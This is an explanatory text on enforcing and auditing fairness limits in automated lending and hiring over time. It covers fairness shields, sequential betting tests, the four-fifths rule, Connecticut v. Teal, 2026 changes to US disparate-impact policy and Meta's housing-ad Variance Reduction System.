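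Suppose the limit is 10 points, group A has finished with 6 approvals out of 10, and group B has 4 out of 8 with two applicants to come. The lender's system recommends refusing the ninth. If the shield accepts this, it must ensure the tenth is approved, because 5 out of 10 leaves a gap of 10 points and 4 out of 10 leaves 20. If each override carries a penalty of 1 and the system approves half of B's applicants, the shield waits, because the expected penalty is 0.5 for waiting and 1 for overriding now. If the system then recommends refusing the tenth applicant too, the shield approves that person only because of their place in the queue.

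The shield's choice of which decisions to change would be less arbitrary if the cost of changing a recommendation rose with the system's confidence in it, since the shield would then tend to change borderline cases. Cano and colleagues allow for such costs, but they used a constant cost in their experiments.

Tests of the shields used four standard datasets, including American income data and German credit data, with limits between 5 and 20 points. Without shields, the systems broke the limit at the end of the period in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equality of opportunity. With shields, they never broke it, and this is guaranteed even if the shield's forecast of future applicants is wrong, although the shield may then interfere more than necessary. Computing a shield took about one second and 30 megabytes of memory for demographic parity over 100 decisions, and 1.5 seconds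 and 1.3 gigabytes for equality of opportunity over 75 decisions.

With a limit of 10 points, shields for demographic parity lowered accuracy by at most 9 percentage points and usually by much less, while shields for equality of opportunity lowered it by about 2 to 60 points. The equality of opportunity shields also face the selective labels problem, because they require information after each decision about whether the applicant was qualified.

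Cano and colleagues offer three ways to continue from one period to the next. Each limits something different.

The simplest method is to reuse the same shield and reset the counts each period. If the period is a month, this enforces a per-step limit on the realised monthly rates. Because of Simpson's paradox, the pooled gap over several months can still exceed the limit, unless the two groups have equal numbers of applicants each month.

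The shield can also keep both groups' approval rates within a fixed band, such as 45% to 55%, so that they are never more than 10 points apart. A group's pooled rate is a weighted average of its monthly rates, so it stays in the band too, and the shield limits both the monthly and the pooled gap. But when a group has few applicants, there may be no possible rate inside the band. With two applicants, for example, the rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, all of which are outside a band from 20% to 40%. For a band 10 points wide, the guarantee requires at least 10 people from each group in every period, and the shield doesn't intervene if there are fewer.

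The last option is to compute a new shield at the start of each period, taking all earlier decisions into account. This keeps the gap, pooled over all decisions to date, within the limit at the end of every period, provided that enough people from both groups have applied. The gap within a single period can still be far above the limit if earlier periods offset it.

The tests ran for 10 periods of 50 decisions each and checked the pooled gap to date. The accuracy losses are for a limit of 10 points.

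| Shield | Runs within the limit: demographic parity | Accuracy lost, in points | Runs within the limit: equality of opportunity | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shield each period | 95.7% | 2.0 to 8.5 | 100% | 3.0 to 62.1 |
| Fixed band | 83.1% | 6.0 to 11.9 | 56.4% | 3.2 to 10.7 |
| New shield each period | 100% | 0.5 to 2.1 | 100% | 2.3 to 14.3 |

The new shields did best in this comparison, which measured the gap they were designed to limit. Measuring each month's gap separately could have ranked the methods differently. The fixed band did worst mainly because periods often had too few people from one group, and the shield then did nothing. For equality of opportunity, this also explains why it reduced accuracy relatively little.

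### Why an average is slow to correct

How quickly a shield can repair a breach depends on what the limit measures. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, treat decisions as a series of coin tosses, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. A decision-maker can always correct the present chance of approval by changing it. The average of past results moves much more slowly. If M_t is the average after t decisions and x_t is the latest result, then

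M_t = M_(t−1) + (x_t − M_(t−1)) / t.

Both x_t and the old average lie between 0 and 1, so the t-th decision can change the average by at most 1/t. Suppose a lender has approved 70% of a group's applicants and the rate must fall to 60%. Even if the lender refuses everyone in the group from now on, the number of refusals it needs grows in proportion to the number of decisions it has already made about that group.

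| Decisions so far | Refusals needed to go from 70% to 60% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 1,667 |

New discrimination also takes longer to show. If a lender has approved half of 10,000 applicants from group B and then refuses the next 100, the group's overall approval rate falls only from 50% to 49.5%. A shield that tracks the gap across all decisions to date would probably allow all these refusals. It protects each new applicant less as the record grows, whereas a shield that restarts every month would react within that month.

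The high-probability requirement described earlier caps the chance of ever breaking the limit. The same work contrasts it with a weaker guarantee, which allows a small chance of a breach at each check. With a 5% chance at each of 12 independent monthly checks, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 46%, and if the checks continue indefinitely, a breach is practically certain.

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) offers the stronger guarantee for a running average. Earlier shields either leave a decision alone or overrule it with certainty. An energy shield overrules only decisions that would move the average further from a chosen point, and the probability that it does so rises with the average's distance from that point. One formula in the paper sets this probability at 4(M − 0.5)², where M is the share of approvals so far. When 60% of decisions so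 far are approvals, the shield overrules 4% of new approvals. It overrules 16% at 70% and 64% at 90%.

The user sets a wide range for the short term and a narrow one for the long term. After a starting period, the average should stay within the wide range at all times with high probability, and in the long run it should settle within the narrow one. If the lender's own policy approves 65% of applicants and the target is 50%, the shield ends up overruling 15% of decisions to bring the average down to the target.

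The general formula for the short-term guarantee is loose. For a range of 10 points on either side of the long-run average, it puts the chance of being outside the range at a given moment below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions. The researchers therefore calculate the early probabilities exactly and use the formula only for the distant future. A starting period is unavoidable because an approval rate between 60% and 70%, for example, is impossible after four decisions. But choosing its length is also a moral decision, because the guarantee doesn't cover people who apply during it. The researchers give the example of a college that waits two years before judging the results.

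They also built a version for the gap between two groups' pooled approval rates and compared it with two of the 2024 shields on income, credit and criminal-justice data. The energy shield had a short-term limit of 15 points and a long-term limit of 7.5, while the older shields had a limit of 15. These are averages over all the tests, each with 500 people.

| Shield | Gap after a third of the run | Gap at the end | Decisions overruled |
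|---|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 4.3 points | 2.6 points | 25 |
| Same shield each period | 4.5 points | 3.6 points | 24 |
| New shield each period | 7.2 points | 7.2 points | 6 |

The energy shield overrode about four times as many decisions as the shield recomputed each period, and it left a much smaller gap. The recomputed shield met its own limit with few overrides because it let the gap stay closer to that limit.

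If the lender's policy changes unpredictably, no useful shield can guarantee that the average settles at a chosen point, but a strong enough energy shield can still keep the average within a range in the long run. All these guarantees concern the average so far. A supervisor could add a second shield that counts each month separately, but the two shields might require opposite decisions about the same applicant, for example when group B is ahead over the whole record but behind this month.

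## Over what period do auditors and the law measure disparity?

A shield can change the lender's decisions, but an outside auditor usually sees only the record of them. Monthly approval rates can differ between groups by chance even if the lender gives both the same probability of approval, which is the main statistical reason for measuring disparity over a longer period.

### How often chance breaks a monthly limit

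Suppose the lender receives 50 applications a month from each group, every applicant has a 50% chance of approval, and κ is 10 points. The typical size of the gap between the two approval rates, measured by its standard deviation, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.10,

or 10 points, the same as the limit. On a normal curve, about 32% of values lie more than one standard deviation from the average, so chance alone breaks the limit in about 32% of months. The probability of twelve months without a breach is 0.68 to the power of 12, or about 1%. The normal curve is only an approximation here. With 50 applicants per group the gap moves in steps of 2 points, so the smallest breach is 12 points, and an exact count gives 27% a month and 98% over a year.

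Pooling the whole year's data gives each group 600 applicants and lowers the standard deviation to 2.9 points. The limit is then almost 3.5 standard deviations away, and the disparity exceeds it by chance in about one year in two thousand.

| Period | Applicants per group | Typical chance gap | Probability of more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 10 points | 32% |
| 3 months | 150 | 5.8 points | 8% |
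| 6 months | 300 | 4.1 points | 1.4% |
| 12 months | 600 | 2.9 points | 0.05% |

Unlike the signed average, the absolute average does not shrink as the period gets longer. This lender's monthly gaps average about 8 points in size, so the absolute average stays near 8 however many months the auditor includes. A perfectly even-handed lender would therefore exceed a 5-point limit on the absolute average almost every year.

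An auditor who wants to keep a per-step limit can allow a margin for chance. If the auditor reacts only to monthly gaps of 30 percentage points or more, the probability of a false alarm during a year falls to about 4%. But if the lender's true approval rates are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, a gap that large appears in only about one month in five.

The other simple remedy is to make each step larger. To keep the probability of a chance breach at 5% per check, the auditor needs about 190 applicants per group, which takes this lender almost four months. To keep it at 5% over all twelve checks, the auditor needs about 410 applicants per group for each check, which takes more than eight months. A small lender's step may therefore have to last most of a year, and a per-step limit then allows nearly as much averaging as an annual one.

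### A test that allows constant checking

Auditors often don't want to wait until a fixed date to test for disparity. But an ordinary significance test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only if it is run once, on a fixed amount of data. Each time the test is repeated on new data, there is another chance of a false alarm.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks. They ask the reader to imagine a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. Suppose she starts with £1. In each round she chooses a stake, λ, and then sees one decision from each group. Her money is multiplied by

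1 + λ (x_A − x_B),

where x is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. A positive stake is a bet that the lender favours A, and a negative one is a bet that it favours B. If both groups have the same chance of approval, no choice of stake makes her richer on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then puts her chance of ever reaching £20 at 1 in 20 or less. The auditor can declare the lender unfair as soon as she gets there, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole audit.

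Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the auditor starts with £1 and stakes 20% of her money on each bet that A is favoured. In a typical month with 50 pairs of applicants, only A's applicant gets the loan in 18 pairs and only B's in 8. The other 24 pairs leave her money unchanged. After one month she has 1.2^18 × 0.8^8, or about £4.47. After a second month like it she has £19.95, so she would have a finding at about that point.

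A real auditor doesn't know in advance which group the lender favours or by how much. The method of Chugg and colleagues starts the stake at zero and adjusts it after each round, between −0.5 and 0.5, based on the gaps so far. The expected time to detect a gap is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a gap half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

The same test works for a limit κ above zero. The sceptic splits her money between two bets, one on a gap in each direction, and each bet pays only to the extent that the gap exceeds κ. The auditor stops when either half has grown 40-fold. Detection time depends on how far the true gap exceeds the limit. By the researchers' formula, if κ is 10 points, a gap of 12 takes at least 25 times as long to detect as a gap of 20, so a lender slightly over its limit could go undetected for years.

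Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and health insurance data. When the ordinary tests were not corrected for repetition, they raised far more false alarms than the nominal rate. In the few cases where they detected unfairness sooner than betting did, their false alarm rate was above 50%. Making each successive test stricter fixed the excess of false alarms when conditions were stable, but it slowed detection. Betting stayed within its nominal false alarm rate, and at any given rate it almost always detected unfairness fastest.

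When conditions change, the method is guaranteed to detect unfairness only if a system becomes unfair at some point and stays unfair. If the groups' approval rates diverge and later come back together, the test may miss the gap, although Chugg and colleagues expect it to detect one that lasts long enough. They considered it too demanding to guarantee detection of every short period of unfairness.

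A supervisor with a per-step limit could instead start a new test each month and raise the target from £20 to £240, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over twelve months at 5%. If approval rates were 80% and 20%, a sceptic staking 0.5 in the right direction would typically reach £240 after about 24 pairs, halfway through the month. At rates of 60% and 40%, the sceptic would typically end the month with about £7, even with the best fixed stake. With so few applicants, a monthly test can detect only extreme disparity.

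Cano and colleagues calculate what it costs to be right at every check instead of at one. If a group's chance of approval never changes, the margin of error around its observed approval rate after t decisions is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2t)

for a single check, where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5% and 600 decisions, that is 5.5 points either way. A margin that holds at all checks together is about 12 points.

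These margins can mislead if the lender's conduct changes slowly. Cano and colleagues give the example of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time, with rare switches between them. In the long run, half the tosses are heads. But a monitor designed for a single coin will soon report, with high confidence, a long-run rate close to that of the coin in use. An auditor who wants the true long-run rate has to wait through several switches.

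### The four-fifths rule

American employment law has long allowed disparity to be measured over a longer period when the numbers are small. In August 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, and three other agencies issued guidelines on hiring and promotion in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The guidelines apply to employers, not lenders.

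Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of *adverse impact* if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires 60% of men and 45% of women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold. If a hiring procedure has an adverse impact, the employer must usually show that it is a valid way to choose people for the job.

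The four-fifths rule limits a ratio, so it permits a gap of up to a fifth of the higher rate, which is 18 percentage points when the higher rate is 90% and 2 points when it is 10%. Chance matters most at low rates. With 50 applicants from each group and the same true selection rate for both, an employer that selects half of them fails the test about a quarter of the time, and one that selects a tenth fails about 69% of the time. Even over a full year with 600 applicants from each group, the second employer still fails about 20% of the time.

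The guidelines therefore don't treat four-fifths as a strict limit. A larger difference may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A smaller one may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. When figures suggest adverse impact but come from too few cases to be reliable, the agencies may look at the procedure's results "over a longer period of time", or at its results in similar circumstances elsewhere.

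Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2000), employers with more than 100 employees should check for adverse impact at least once a year, for every group that makes up at least 2% of the relevant workforce. If there are too few selections to tell, the employer should keep collecting data until there are enough or the job has changed substantially, so the period has no fixed maximum length.

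If a selection process had an adverse impact in one year and no longer does, the employer should keep collecting detailed figures on each part of the process for at least two more years. A good second year does not offset the first, whereas it could under a two-year average. The longer period in the guidelines is meant to give better evidence about one procedure, and nothing in them allows an employer to plan a bad year and balance it later.

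### Annual audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially helps decide whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the rate for the most selected group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The comparison covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, and the auditor may leave out a category with less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 50% and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help someone bring a claim under other laws.

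The one-year rule applies to the age of the audit, not the period that the data cover. The city hasn't fixed that period and doesn't require separate figures for each month. Suppose 50 people from each group apply every month. In January, a tool selects 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 25%, and for the rest of the year it selects 50% of each group. The annual rates are 52.5% and 47.5%, a ratio of 90%, so the tool passes the four-fifths test. The 5-point gap also isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

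The city also lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that has used the tool before may rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own data. Combining data gives larger samples, which helps with small groups, but the combined figures can mask one employer's poor results, just as yearly figures can mask a poor January.

### A fair result after an unfair test

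The guidelines also allow for averaging across the stages of one selection process. If the whole process has no adverse impact, the EEOC and the other agencies will usually not examine its separate parts. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court decided whether an employer could use this principle, called the *bottom line*, as a defence.

Connecticut required candidates for permanent promotion to supervisor to pass a written test. Four Black employees who had already held the job provisionally failed the test and sued. Before the trial, the state made its promotions from among those who had passed, using a method that favoured Black candidates.

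| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 68% |
| Promoted, of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 249% |
| Promoted, of all who took the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 170% |

The Court ruled five to four that the final result was no defence. Justice Brennan's opinion relied on the wording of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race. The four employees had lost their chance of promotion at the test, and promoting other Black candidates did not restore it. The state could still defend the test by showing that it was related to the job.

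Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the majority had confused individual claims of deliberate discrimination with claims of disparate impact. Because a disparate impact claim depends on statistics about a group, he thought the result for the group should decide it. He also warned that the ruling could backfire, since an employer could avoid liability by combining the test score with other factors in one overall decision, and could then promote fewer Black candidates than Connecticut had. Other employers might give up testing or turn to quotas.

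Powell's point about combined scores also applies to time periods. Whether a disparity counts can depend on how an employer divides its process into separate decisions, much as a monthly gap depends on when the month begins. A per-step limit gives a lender a reason to ask for longer steps, just as the majority's rule gives an employer a reason to merge stages.

The case is only a partial guide to repeated decisions. The objection to compensating one member of a group by favouring another still applies. But in Connecticut a single set of candidates went through two different procedures, and failing the first ended their chances. A lender usually applies one procedure to new applicants every month, so several months of data are better evidence about that procedure than a single month. A refused applicant may also be able to try again.

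*Teal* therefore does not support requiring every month to meet the four-fifths test separately. Its reasoning applies more closely to repeated decisions if the lender changes its rules partway through. Suppose a lender uses a cut-off that excludes most of group B until June, then a lenient one that favours the group. The two rules are different practices that harm different people, like the test and the promotions in Connecticut, and averaging over the year would hide the first rule's effect.

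### American rules in late 2026

The federal government no longer supports disparate-impact theory, the principle behind the four-fifths rule. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, declared the EEOC's interpretation, including the 1978 guidelines, unconstitutional.

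It objects that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers towards racial proportionality. In its view, unequal effects matter only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination. According to the Justice Department's summary of the opinion, a claimant must show that a specific practice directly caused the unequal results and identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less inequality.

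Former EEOC leaders dispute this. In a response described by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the ban on disparate impact as compatible with the ban on intentional discrimination. They also criticise the opinion for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

The opinion doesn't change the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Private claims and claims under state law remain possible, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In June, the lawyer Christopher Patrick told SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, that the guidelines were still codified and that courts continued to cite them.

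A rule that took effect on 31 July removed references to the guidelines from the regulations for federal personnel, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC plans to rescind its version of the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but no final rule had appeared by early December. The rescission would not bind the other agencies that adopted the guidelines.

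If courts accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's view, the pattern of disparity over time would still matter, but as evidence of intent. A gap that always favours the same group, or one that appears just after a manager changes the rules, can be such evidence. An isolated gap in a small sample, or an annual ratio just below 80%, would be very weak evidence.

### Housing advertisements on Facebook

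Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used a system that measures disparity over the run of each advertisement instead of over a month or a year. In 2022 the US government accused the company of violating fair housing law by showing housing advertisements to some groups more than others. As part of the settlement, Meta built this system, called the *Variance Reduction System*, and began using it for American housing advertisements in January 2023.

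The system compares the people eligible to see an advertisement, based on the audience the advertiser chose, with the people Meta showed it to. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 62% of the views, the variance for sex is 12 percentage points. Meta makes the same comparison for race and ethnicity, which it estimates from information such as surnames and postcodes.

Once enough people have seen an advertisement, the system measures the variance and adjusts how strongly the advertisement competes for the next viewers. It repeats this throughout the campaign. Waiting for enough viewers reduces the influence of chance, but it leaves the first views uncorrected. The system works much like the penalty in the method of Du and colleagues, which changes with the disparity. Early views that go mostly to men can be balanced by later ones that go mostly to women, but the later views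 help no one if the landlord has found a tenant in the first week.

The settlement's targets limited the variance for each advertisement but allowed exceptions. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements when comparing by sex, and for 81.0% when comparing by estimated race and ethnicity. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked compliance, and court supervision was due to last until June 2026.

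These targets differ from both a per-step limit and an average limit. Each advertisement counted once, as either within the limit or above it, so Meta could not use a perfectly balanced advertisement to offset one with a variance of 20%. Out of 1,000 advertisements, 83 could exceed the limit for sex and 190 the limit for race, by any amount. A limit on the absolute average would instead have counted a variance of 60% six times as heavily as one of 10%.

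Meta's engineers reported a significant reduction in the measured variance after they introduced the system for all American users. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), outside researchers Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system by buying advertisements themselves. They confirmed that it reduced variance, but found that advertisers paid more for each person they reached. They also criticised the settlement for counting views instead of people. If one woman sees an advertisement for a home ten times and ten men see it once each, women and men have the same number of views, but ten times as many men have heard about the home.
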